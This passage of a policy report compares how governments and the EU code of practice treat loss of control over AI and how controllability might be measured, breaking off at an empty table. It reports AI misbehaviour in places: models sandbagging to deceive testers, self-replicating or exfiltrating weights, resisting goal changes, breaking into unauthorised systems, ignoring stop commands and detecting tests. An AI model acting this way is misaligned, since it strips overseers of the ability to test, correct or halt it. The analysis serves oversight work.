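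The Accord is comparable to pledges by Chinese companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. Their promises included setting up safety teams and testing their models. The American pledge has the advantage of deadlines and the president's attention, but it also depends on the companies' willingness to keep it.

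The American strategy ranks slightly higher than the Chinese one on the four levels because it names the agencies that should do research on control. This doesn't show that the US government cares more about the problem, since it wanted the research for its military usefulness and attached no budget to the commitment. The Chinese government has put its warnings in technical guidance, where companies and standards writers are more likely to use them than if they were in a broad economic plan.

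### How each side reads the other

American officials often read Chinese AI policy as an effort to extend the Communist Party's power. On this reading, "controllable" AI means AI that the Party controls. The Action Plan reflects this view. CSET's summary describes proposals to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies, and the same suspicion motivates the evaluation of Chinese models for party talking points.

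Good evidence supports part of this reading. The 2017 plan's word for control does refer to management by an authority, and Chinese regulators do require AI companies to prevent political content that the Party forbids. But this reading doesn't explain the safety framework's warning about self-replicating AI, since censors don't need such a warning to justify controlling what a chatbot writes. The simplest explanation is that the framework treats loss of control as a risk in its own right, whatever other purposes Chinese AI policy serves.

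Chinese specialists have their own reasons for suspicion. Li (2026), in *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as a "strategic engine" of great-power competition. Li directs the institute for science, technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state think tank. The paper describes the tension between security control and innovation as one of several paradoxes that hold back global governance. It also presents developing countries as opposing technological hegemony through groups such as BRICS.

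A reader in Beijing who already held this outlook would find support for it in the American documents. The Action Plan begins with the goal of dominance and justifies research on control by its value to national security. At a summit in India in February 2026, American officials also rejected global governance of AI in favour of national sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That reader could reasonably conclude that the United States wants controllable AI mainly so it can use more AI against its rivals.

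That conclusion also overlooks that better control over American models would protect Chinese organisations, even if the Pentagon gained from the same research. The Accord followed incidents in which American models broke into systems that their developers had never meant them to access, and the next systems could include computers in China.

Li's proposals are more conciliatory than the diagnosis. They include scientifically defined risk thresholds, safety "red lines", and small cooperative projects that could grow. A threshold needs a quantity, so the proposed thresholds come closer to a measure of control than anything in the Chinese strategies. But they are a scholar's suggestion, and the State Council has not made them a target.

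## What do Britain, the EU, Canada and the advanced Asia-Pacific economies commit to?

Britain named misaligned AI as a risk in its 2021 national strategy, but its 2025 plan has only a general recommendation on safety research. The EU's most detailed provisions on loss of control are in a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, while its AI strategies focus on industry. Canada funds model testing without naming the risk. None of the three has attached a figure to people's ability to stop or correct AI systems. In Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, the clearest provisions on human control are in laws and guidance.

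### Britain's sentence on AGI

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a short passage on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would mean for Britain and the world.

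On its own, the sentence is only a mention, and it concerns alignment and does not address whether anyone could stop such a system. The strategy counts as a commitment because of the actions that follow. The Office for AI, which was in charge of the strategy, was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including assessing the government's technical expertise. Officials were also to work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

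The commitment was weak because neither action had a budget or a deadline, although the same list of actions set a date of early 2022 for a white paper on regulation. The Office for AI, which was responsible for the work, has since become part of the science and technology department and no longer exists under that name.

The government came close to linking this risk with measurement. At the end of the strategy, it promised to publish quantitative indicators regularly, partly "to hold ourselves to account". In the passage on risk, it promised a more precise and timely way of monitoring progress in AI. But it did not say that any of the indicators would cover long-term risk.

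### The 2025 action plan and its updates

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) aims "to boost growth, raise living standards, transform public services" and create the British companies of the future, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Koundouri and colleagues did not find the term AGI in the plan.

One of the plan's 50 recommendations still addressed safety, calling for continued support and expansion of the AI Safety Institute, including its research on model evaluations. This counts as a commitment under the rule for safety institutes because it names a body and an action. It is less specific about the risk than the 2021 strategy, since a government could follow it by testing models only for their usefulness to hackers.

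In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had completed 38 of the 50 actions in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The law firm Lewis Silkin called this "a solid C" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. According to MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026), the completed regulatory work included funding for AI assurance, which checks whether systems work as intended, and for regulators to improve their AI skills. It also included a consultation on a "regulatory sandbox", where companies could get quicker approval for AI products.

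Assurance could eventually cover controllability, for example by checking whether a hospital's AI agent stops on command. But the count of 38 measures only how many tasks officials finished, and finishing all 50 would not show that anyone had better control of AI. The other headline figures in an infographic for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) include investment pledges, computing capacity and five designated zones for data centres.

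### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which has its own remit and funding, does much of Britain's work on loss of control. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers gave it its present name in February 2025. They wanted it to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and to leave bias and freedom of speech to others.

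The institute continued to work on control after its name changed. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million whose partners included Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. It also tests whether AI agents exceed their instructions when given the chance, and its count of unsanctioned actions, described earlier, came from such tests.

The institute has specialist staff, money and a research programme, so its work clearly counts as a commitment. But it relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, and it has no power to stop a release. Its existence also helps explain the gap in the 2025 plan. Britain had no such body when the 2021 strategy was published, so the strategy was the obvious place to raise the risk. By 2025, ministers could leave the subject to the institute and write a plan about growth.

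### The EU's strategies and its law

The European Commission published two AI strategies in 2025. The AI Continent Action Plan, from April, covers computing infrastructure, data, skills, adoption and simpler regulation. The Apply AI Strategy, from October, promotes AI in public services and in industries such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing. Neither strategy focuses on control of AI systems. The Apply AI Strategy provides for an observatory to monitor AI trends and the effects of AI in different sectors. The observatory would be a natural place to track any indicator of controllability.

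The Commission had less need to put safety in these plans because the EU already had a law on it. Article 14 of the AI Act is the most direct provision on stopping AI in any of these jurisdictions. It requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that the people overseeing them can intervene or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

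Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a design requirement but no maximum response time or failure rate. Whether it applies depends on what people use a system for. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, so the EU has separate rules for companies that build these models.

### What the EU's code asks of a developer

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments for models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for widespread harm that the most capable models could cause. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must take six main steps.

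1. **Write a framework.** The developer describes how it will assess risks, which risks it will accept and when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger. It must approve this document at least two weeks before releasing a model. It then has five working days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider four risks, which CSET lists as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It must look for other risks too, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
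3. **Analyse each risk.** The developer tests the model, including with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer defines measurable "tiers", at least one of which the model has not reached. It also leaves a safety margin in case its tests were wrong or its safeguards fail.
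5. **Proceed or hold back.** The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. **Report to the AI Office.** By the time of release, the developer submits a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. The report includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

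The code lets a developer acting in good faith delay the full report by up to 15 working days if it has sent an interim one. The developer must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months.

Samwald and colleagues discuss loss of control in detail and list possible causes such as deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI systems. Testers must use methods that reduce the chance that a model will deceive them, for instance by deliberately performing badly. The security rules classify AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, because a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

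Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Measurable, but by the company's own scale

The code's requirement for measurable tiers comes closer to measuring control than anything in the EU's strategies. But each developer chooses its own tiers and must define them by what the model can do. It may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk.

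If a company set its next tier at the point where a model copies itself to an outside server in half of its attempts, that tier would be measurable and could give early warning of a serious danger. It would not show how quickly staff could shut down the copies. The code defines loss of control partly as losing the ability to shut a model down, but none of its eight examples of safety measures is a shutdown mechanism.

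The final estimate of risk doesn't have to be numerical either. A company may describe the likelihood and severity of harm with a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Two developers could therefore both follow the code yet produce results the AI Office could not directly compare.

Outsiders would find a comparison even harder. The AI Office receives unredacted reports, but developers have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details. The EU could build an indicator from these reports by asking every developer to run the same test and publishing the combined results, but the code does not require this, so it counts as a commitment rather than an indicator.

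### When control fails

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents in which a model was directly or indirectly involved. The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the model's involvement.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
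| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run a copy of it. The five-day deadline therefore covers one of the clearest possible losses of control, a model escaping from its developer. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response so far. A final report, with a root-cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident.

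These deadlines apply only to incidents that cause serious harm. If an agent ignored repeated commands to stop but did little damage, its developer would probably not have to file an incident report. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails might well be such a case. A developer may have to revise its Model Report after a near miss, but only if the near miss seriously undermines the case that the model is safe. A count of serious incidents would therefore miss many of the smaller failures that could show whether control was getting better or worse.

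### The code's legal force in late 2026

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Commission press release that lists "loss of control over the model" as one such risk. The Act itself refers to control only in its introductory recitals, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties.

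The European Commission and the code's drafters, in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, describe the code as one way to meet the legal duty. A company that refuses to sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. Samwald and colleagues note that even following every step of the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

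The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late 2026, a developer that neglected the risk of loss of control could therefore be fined under the Act, though not for breaking the code itself.

Schwab and colleagues found that, in their sample, only the EU has a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. They also report doubts about that duty's reach. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and others point out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and do the extra paperwork only for Europe. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and changing a model for each market would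 cost too much, so customers outside Europe will benefit from the same precautions. This is probably true of safeguards built into a model but not of reports to the AI Office.

### An unofficial strategy for Europe

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published by a group of experts in September 2026, has no official status, so it is not graded here as an EU strategy. Its contributors wrote in a personal capacity, without funding or direction from any government, company or EU institution, and do not necessarily endorse every part.

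The experts ask how Europe should prepare for the possibility that AI will transform society. Their central concern is guaranteed access to the most capable AI, whether Europeans secure it from foreign companies or build it themselves. They favour securing it from foreign companies because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. They also want to protect Europeans from sudden shocks caused by AI, a subject largely missing from the Commission's two industrial plans.

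Access mainly concerns control over supply, and a guaranteed right to use an American model would not enable a European hospital to stop the model. Even writers who assume AI will be transformative can treat dependence on foreign suppliers as the first concern.

### Canada pays for testing

Canada's 2026 strategy, "AI for All", opens with a chapter on protection that calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust". The risks the chapter describes are mostly present-day ones, such as unfair decisions in hiring and lending, deepfakes, disinformation and the misuse of personal data, and do not include loss of control.

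The nearest passage is a profile of LawZero, a non-profit founded in Montreal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also helped draft the EU code. LawZero is developing AI to oversee the agents that frontier companies deploy and to help keep AI aligned with human interests. The profile does not commit the government to anything. Elsewhere, the government promises to support research on Canadian models "built with safety at their core", but gives no budget for it.

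The strategy does fund the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with the $50 million mentioned earlier. The institute opened in November 2024 with $50 million over five years, so the new money could roughly double its funding. But that is only about 2 percent of the strategy's total spending, which Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, puts at $2.3 billion. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI will also get $50 million.

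Several other safety measures have no price or deadline:

- A "Canada Trusted AI" certificate will help people identify trustworthy products. The government has not explained what a product must do to earn one.
- Officials will work with frontier companies to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats.
- Canada and Germany will develop shared standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI through their new Sovereign Technology Alliance.
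- The civil service will keep a "human in the loop" for important decisions.

The last of these comes closest to a commitment on control, but it covers only the government's own use of AI. Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee that the person can do anything useful. An official might have to approve hundreds of recommendations a day, or might notice a mistake only after an agent has acted on it.

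When the Canadian government writes about control, it usually means control over supply. It wants Canadians to have "a meaningful degree of sovereign control" over the technology they depend on, and data centres that operate under Canadian law. Its new AI "missions", which start with healthcare, are supposed to have "clear, measurable targets". A mission on stopping AI agents could follow the same model, but the government has not proposed one.

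### The complaint about missing details

Critics noticed the imbalance on the day of the launch. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) reported that the plan lacked details on how the government would protect Canadians from AI's possible harms. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (The Canadian Press, 2026) called the plan as a whole "light on timelines and details".

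The text supports the complaint, because none of the main actions in the chapter on protection has a deadline, while the government set dates for its goals on jobs, business adoption and a supercomputer. The government's planned laws on privacy and online safety may supply some of the missing detail, but they would deal with data, deepfakes and chatbots, so they might add little on loss of control. The reporters' criticism was about harm in general, and it is not evidence that the Canadian public was asking for rules on AI shutdown.

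According to *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026), the strategy is meant to guide the use of AI across the economy for ten years. The government has promised to review it as the technology changes, so it could add a measure of controllability before the ten years are up. For now, the funding for the safety institute places Canada at the commitment level, but only weakly, because the institute could spend all the money on risks other than loss of control.

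### Japan and South Korea

Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 under a law passed that May. The law is meant to promote AI as well as manage its risks, and it has no fines for developers. Japan has had an AI safety institute since February 2024.

Japan contributed more clearly on control through the G7, the group of large advanced democracies, which it chaired in 2023. In the group's Hiroshima Process, governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks that include models copying themselves or training other models. This commitment, which Japan shares with the rest of the G7, covers something close to loss of control.

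South Korea has put more into law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has two provisions relevant to control. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any system trained with a very large amount of computing power. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for uses such as healthcare and energy, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it.

Neither duty mentions loss of control, though a Korean developer could include that danger in its assessment, and a regulator could ask it to. The government's separate AI action plan aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, but that rank is a poor measure of whether people can control the systems it builds. South Korea opened its own safety institute in November 2024.

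### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's second national AI strategy dates from December 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. The government has dealt with agents in later documents, including a voluntary governance framework published in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to choose points at which the agent must wait for a person's approval.

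Whether such a checkpoint works can depend on where an organisation puts it. Yue's instruction to wait for approval was only text in her agent's memory. A checkpoint outside the agent, such as an email account that deletes nothing until a person confirms, would not have depended on that memory. The Singaporean framework counts as a commitment because it gives organisations specific actions to take, but it sets no standard for how often the checkpoints must work.

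Singapore also has a safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, and organised the research agenda described earlier, which lists interruptibility among its principles. It has been more active on control than one would expect from its 2023 strategy.

Australia's National AI Plan, from December 2025, includes about A$30 million for a new AI safety institute to monitor and test advanced AI. The government also moved away from an earlier proposal for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk uses and will rely mainly on existing laws. Canada's strategy mentions cooperation with the Australian institute on evaluation. As in Canada, the funding is a commitment to safety testing in general.

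Australian guidance is more direct. In October 2025, the federal government recommended six practices to businesses, including "Maintain human control". The New South Wales framework described earlier goes further but applies only to that state's agencies. An Australian company could therefore follow the national advice without testing whether its AI can be stopped.

### Grades for strategies and other instruments

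Six of the seven jurisdictions' policies include a safety institute, and in the EU the AI Office does similar work. These institutes do not always have authority over developers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. An institute that discovers a model resists shutdown may therefore have to rely on the company, or another part of government, to respond.

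The table separates commitments that name a control problem from those that cover safety testing in general. It does not grade the strategies of Japan, South Korea and Singapore, because a grade depends on a strategy's exact wording and cannot be inferred from the existence of a law or institute.

| Jurisdiction | Level in the strategy | Level in other official instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2021 strategy: commitment on misaligned AGI. 2025 plan: commitment on safety research in general | AI Security Institute: commitment |
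| EU | AI Continent and Apply AI: none among the main subjects | AI Act and code of practice: commitment |
| Canada | "AI for All": commitment on safety testing in general | Rules on automated government decisions: commitment on human oversight |
| Japan | Ungraded | G7 code of conduct: commitment on self-copying models |
| South Korea | Ungraded | AI Basic Act: commitment on human supervision, without naming loss of control |
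| Singapore | Ungraded | Framework for AI agents: commitment |
| Australia | 2025 plan: commitment on safety testing in general | Federal guidance and New South Wales framework: commitment |

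## How do India, Russia, the Gulf states, Africa and Latin America treat the risk?

Of this group, India addresses loss of control most explicitly. In guidelines published in November 2025, an official committee listed it as one of six AI risks and recommended human oversight, but set no numerical target or deadline. In Russia, the Gulf and the African Union, the evidence suggests more concern about dependence on foreign technology than about loss of control. Most of these governments rely on frontier models built elsewhere. They have little say in how developers build those models, but they can decide whether anyone at home uses them.

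### India's fifth risk

India's national AI strategy dates from 2018. A committee appointed by the IT ministry wrote newer guidance, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 public submissions. The guidelines list six risks: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security.

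To guard against loss of control, the committee proposed that people be able to review or override a system's outputs at critical decision points. For systems too fast for people to keep up with, such as those used in high-speed share trading, it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits. This is more realistic than a general promise of human oversight, because nobody can usefully approve thousands of trades a second. It also fits the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, which allows the controller to be another system.

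The committee then recommended that India "require human oversight and other safeguards", especially in critical infrastructure. The word "require" is stronger than the language in the rest of the document. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at present and advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". A bank or power company would therefore have to install a circuit breaker only if a regulator required one. None of the short-, medium- or long-term tasks in the action plan deals specifically with loss of control.

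The guidelines are also inconsistent about what human oversight means. The main text describes a "human in the loop" as someone who can override a system before it causes harm, while the glossary defines the phrase as using human expertise to improve a system's performance and reliability. A company could meet the glossary's definition by hiring experts to correct training data and still have nobody able to stop the finished product.

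Official summaries of the guidelines tend to omit loss of control. The committee's ten-point overview names the other five risks but not this one. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of the risks. In a February 2026 document, the bureau did include the principle that people should keep meaningful control of AI "wherever possible", but that qualification leaves open what to do about a system that people cannot control.

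The guidelines still count as a commitment, because they set out specific safeguards and make regulators responsible for their own sectors. The 2018 strategy is harder to compare, because Koundouri and colleagues checked it for AGI rather than loss of control.

India could eventually build an indicator from the national database of AI incidents that the committee proposed, to which organisations would report failures without fear of penalties. The count would depend on which of two definitions officials adopt. The committee quoted the OECD's definition, under which an incident must lead to harm, but its own glossary also covers a system that behaves unpredictably and could cause harm. Under the glossary, an agent that ignored a command to stop would probably count even if someone switched it off before it caused harm. The EU's code of practice would miss many such cases.

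### Russia: strong AI and foreign pressure

The 2019 presidential decree *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation) contains the original text of Russia's AI strategy to 2030. Two passages in that text come close to addressing control.

One concerns neural networks, which are so hard to interpret that people may question and overrule their results. The strategy treats this mainly as an obstacle to adoption, since people who don't understand how AI reaches a result are less likely to trust it. The American Action Plan makes a similar argument about military commanders.

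The other passage is about "strong" AI, which could think, adapt and solve many kinds of problem as a human does. The strategy says creating it could have negative as well as positive consequences. But it attributes these to the social and technological changes that accompany AI, and does not describe a system that resists its operators. It also includes work towards strong AI among the field's promising methods. The 2019 text therefore counts as a mention at most.

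The principles of Russia's strategy include preventing and minimising the risks of using AI. That principle could cover loss of control but doesn't mention it. Another principle is technological sovereignty, meaning that Russians should use domestic AI where they can. The strategy warns that a few leading companies and countries are trying to secure their dominance of the world market.

President Vladimir Putin amended the strategy in February 2024. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) reports that the decree added definitions of strong AI and large generative models, which alone would not raise the grade. TASS, the Russian state news agency, described about 40 pages of changes and quoted one that named "unilateral restrictive measures" by unfriendly countries as a new challenge. Sanctions had given the government reason to worry about losing access to foreign technology.

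Russia addresses some of the engineering through standards. *AI regulation in Russia* (2024), by the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky, lists a standard on functional safety, the discipline of keeping equipment safe when part of it fails, and says it applies to critical infrastructure. The country's AI ethics code is voluntary. In February 2026, Putin created a presidential commission on AI. The tasks reported in TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* concern coordinating the development and use of AI.

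The government must report to the president every year on how it is carrying out the strategy. It could include a figure on control in that report without setting up a new system, but the 2019 decree does not require it to.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money to buy or build AI infrastructure on a scale that few other importers can match. Chatham House reports that the Emirates will host OpenAI's first data centre project outside the United States, part of a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. In its national strategy, the Saudi government aims to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030 and to attract at least $20 billion in investment. HUMAIN, a state-owned company, is investing in Arabic language models.

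These investments give the two governments more control over supply, but hosting the buildings does not give them full control. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data stored abroad. Saudi Arabia wants independence from both American and Chinese AI, but Chatham House notes that the Chinese company Huawei supports the Saudi government's use of cloud computing.

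Hosting a data centre does give a country one way to control a model's behaviour, which is to cut the building's electricity. This would stop every copy of the model running there, but not copies in other countries. It would also shut down any hospital or bank systems in the same building.

The Emirati ethics documents described earlier rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. On its own, such a prohibition is only a mention of the risk, because it forbids an outcome without making anyone responsible for testing for it. The UAE's large share of the prohibitions counted by Schwab and colleagues is therefore less impressive than it looks.

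### How African governments talk about safety

The broadest recent evidence on Africa comes from Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*. They read AI strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten countries and the Union made from 2023 to 2026.

The study coded each strategy for its tone, its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and the detail of its implementation plans. An "enthusiastic" strategy presents AI as an opportunity, an "instrumental" one as a tool that needs managing, and a "cautious" one as something to restrain. All 14 strategies scored high on development. Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies scored high on safety, and six others scored low. The table shows five of the countries.

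| Country | Tone of the strategy | Safety in the strategy | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium to high | Low |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not studied |

Ethiopia has the widest gap between its strategy and its leaders' statements. In 2026 its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often include goals a government cannot carry out, so the lower of the two scores may be closer to Ethiopia's actual priorities.

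A high score on safety is also weak evidence that a country's strategy addresses loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weakened human oversight and AI with goals that conflict with human welfare. They found that governments wrote overwhelmingly about the proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy, for instance, has a formal framework for assessing and categorizing risks, which is more than most countries have, but the study does not report that loss of control is one of the categories.

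The two researchers overstate this result when they conclude that structural risks seemingly receive "no attention at all". Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, which look like structural risks by the researchers' own definition. Their ratings also depend on judgement, and they do not report testing whether another reader would give the same ratings. The finding that African governments concentrate on present harms is still convincing, because it holds across both the strategies and the statements. The researchers also write that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI.

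### The African Union's idea of safety

The main list of risks in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers the environment, bias, privacy, jobs, inequality, democracy, African culture and the possibility that AI developed outside Africa will undermine national sovereignty. It does not include loss of control. Many African governments may have used the document as a template, so their own strategies could repeat the omission.

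The strategy calls for AI to be "safe and secure", which it defines as keeping malicious outsiders out of a system, preventing data leaks, and having operators find and fix any breach quickly. These measures all protect the system from people, so an agent could meet the definition even if it ignored every instruction from its owner.

The passage that comes closest to describing loss of control is about war. A military AI system might wrongly predict a conflict and lead one side to increase its readiness, which the other side's system would classify as a threat. The two sides could then escalate uncontrollably even if both systems operated as instructed.

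The African Union's AI strategy is to be implemented from 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The African Union Commission is to hold an annual conference on AI safety and security and set up an expert group on AI and peace. The strategy also proposes a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. These actions are a commitment to safety in general.

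Two other proposals differ in whether they would cover AI developed abroad. An independent ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems. It would be a strong check on African developers, but a company in California would have no reason to apply. Public registers of the AI systems in use in each country would suit countries that import AI better, because they would list the people affected and any incidents wherever the developer was based.

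### Brazil and Chile

Governments in Latin America and parts of Africa are doing much of their work on AI through legislation. Schwab and colleagues report that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members, and that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample.

Brazil's 2021 strategy contains at most a commitment to create parameters for human intervention in high-risk automated decisions. The commitment concerns decisions such as refusing a loan more than an AI agent that won't stop.

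Latin American governments also had more influence than African ones on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Five of the 11 non-member states that negotiated it were Latin American, and none was African. However, the convention does not cover loss of control.

### Grades

The table leaves out Saudi Arabia, Chile and the five African countries above, because investment goals, bills and general safety scores do not show how firmly a strategy addresses loss of control. For the same reason, it does not grade Russia's 2024 amendments or Brazil's later AI plan.

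| Jurisdiction | Level in the strategy | Level in other official instruments |
|---|---|---|
| India | 2018 strategy: ungraded | 2025 guidelines: commitment on loss of control |
| Russia | 2019 text: mention at most | Functional safety standard: commitment on safety in general |
| United Arab Emirates | Ungraded | Ethics documents: mention of AI that autonomously harms or deceives people |
| African Union | 2024 strategy: commitment on safety and security in general | Ungraded |
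| Brazil | 2021 strategy: commitment at most, on human intervention in automated decisions | Ungraded |

### What an importing country can control

One explanation for these grades is that loss of control, as specialists describe it, is a problem for the countries where developers train frontier models. A government that imports the models has different means of control and needs to ask different questions.

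Suppose a health ministry lets its hospitals use a foreign company's AI agent to order medicines. After the company updates the underlying model, the agent starts placing orders it was told to hold. The ministry cannot retrain the model or make the company do so. It has three blunter powers, each of which requires preparation before the failure.

| Power | What the ministry does | What it needs beforehand |
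|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Keeps the new version out of hospitals | Notice of the update and a way to test it |
| Switch | Moves hospitals to another company's agent | A working alternative that can read the same records |
| Suspend | Cuts off the agent's access to the ordering system | A list of the hospitals using it, and staff who can still place orders by hand |

These powers overlap with the sovereignty that many governments want, but they are meant to let the ministry give up a system, while sovereignty is meant to stop foreigners from taking it away. The two are connected because a hospital that cannot function without an agent will hesitate to switch it off, even when the off switch works. A second supplier helps the hospital both to switch off the agent and to cope if foreigners withdraw it.

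A country can gain more of this power by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where no foreign company can change it. However, the developer cannot repair a dangerous fault in copies it doesn't run, so local staff would have to install the fix or shut the model down.

Anton Leicht, as Schwab and colleagues summarise his position, also thinks AI-importing states should focus on governing how people use AI models, which they can achieve, because they cannot bind the United States government or its developers. In the Schwab sample, prohibitions already deal with what people do with a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do.

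### Failures that begin abroad

A country that imports AI can be harmed by a failure it did not cause. Schwab and colleagues point out that a few developers make the most important decisions about these models while "the risks land globally". A model acquires its abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. An official who inspects one hospital's ordering agent may see no sign of them.

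Being able to refuse, switch or suspend a system also protects a country only from systems it has chosen to use. Claude models entered other organisations' systems before the White House Accord, and this did not depend on those organisations being customers. If an agent running in another country attacked a Kenyan bank, Kenya's government could disconnect the bank, but only the developer, the company hosting the agent or the authorities in that country could stop the agent. Kenya would therefore have good reason to want evidence that they can, such as how long the developer takes to halt every running copy of a model.

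This reply makes a stronger case about countries' interests than about their power. A small country can ask a developer for its shutdown times, but the developer can refuse. Larger importers are more likely to get an answer. India, a huge market with its own AI safety institute, could make such figures a condition of government contracts.

Importers would also need to check that the figures hold in their own countries. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, languages and state capacity differ. An agent that always obeys a typed "stop" in English on a fast connection might respond less reliably to the same command in Amharic, or might never receive it if the network fails. Developers have little reason to test for this unless their customers ask. Only one African country belongs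 to the international network of AI safety institutes. Testing also takes computing power. India's committee recommended giving AI developers and users access to computing power for safety evaluations, and by August 2025 the government was already offering more than 38,000 subsidised AI chips to startups, researchers and developers. Most African governments could not do the same alone.

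## Can controllability be measured, and what would a national indicator look like?

Governments could already measure parts of controllability by counting how often AI agents stop when told to, timing how quickly a developer shuts down a model, and checking whether a hospital can work without its agents. No current test shows whether people could control a highly capable system that was trying to avoid control, and tests are becoming less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested. A national indicator is therefore possible, but it would be better at revealing failures than at proving that a system is safe.

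### Models, developers and governments

A measure can describe how models behave in tests, what developers do, or what the state is able to do.

| Subject | Questions a measure could answer |
|---|---|
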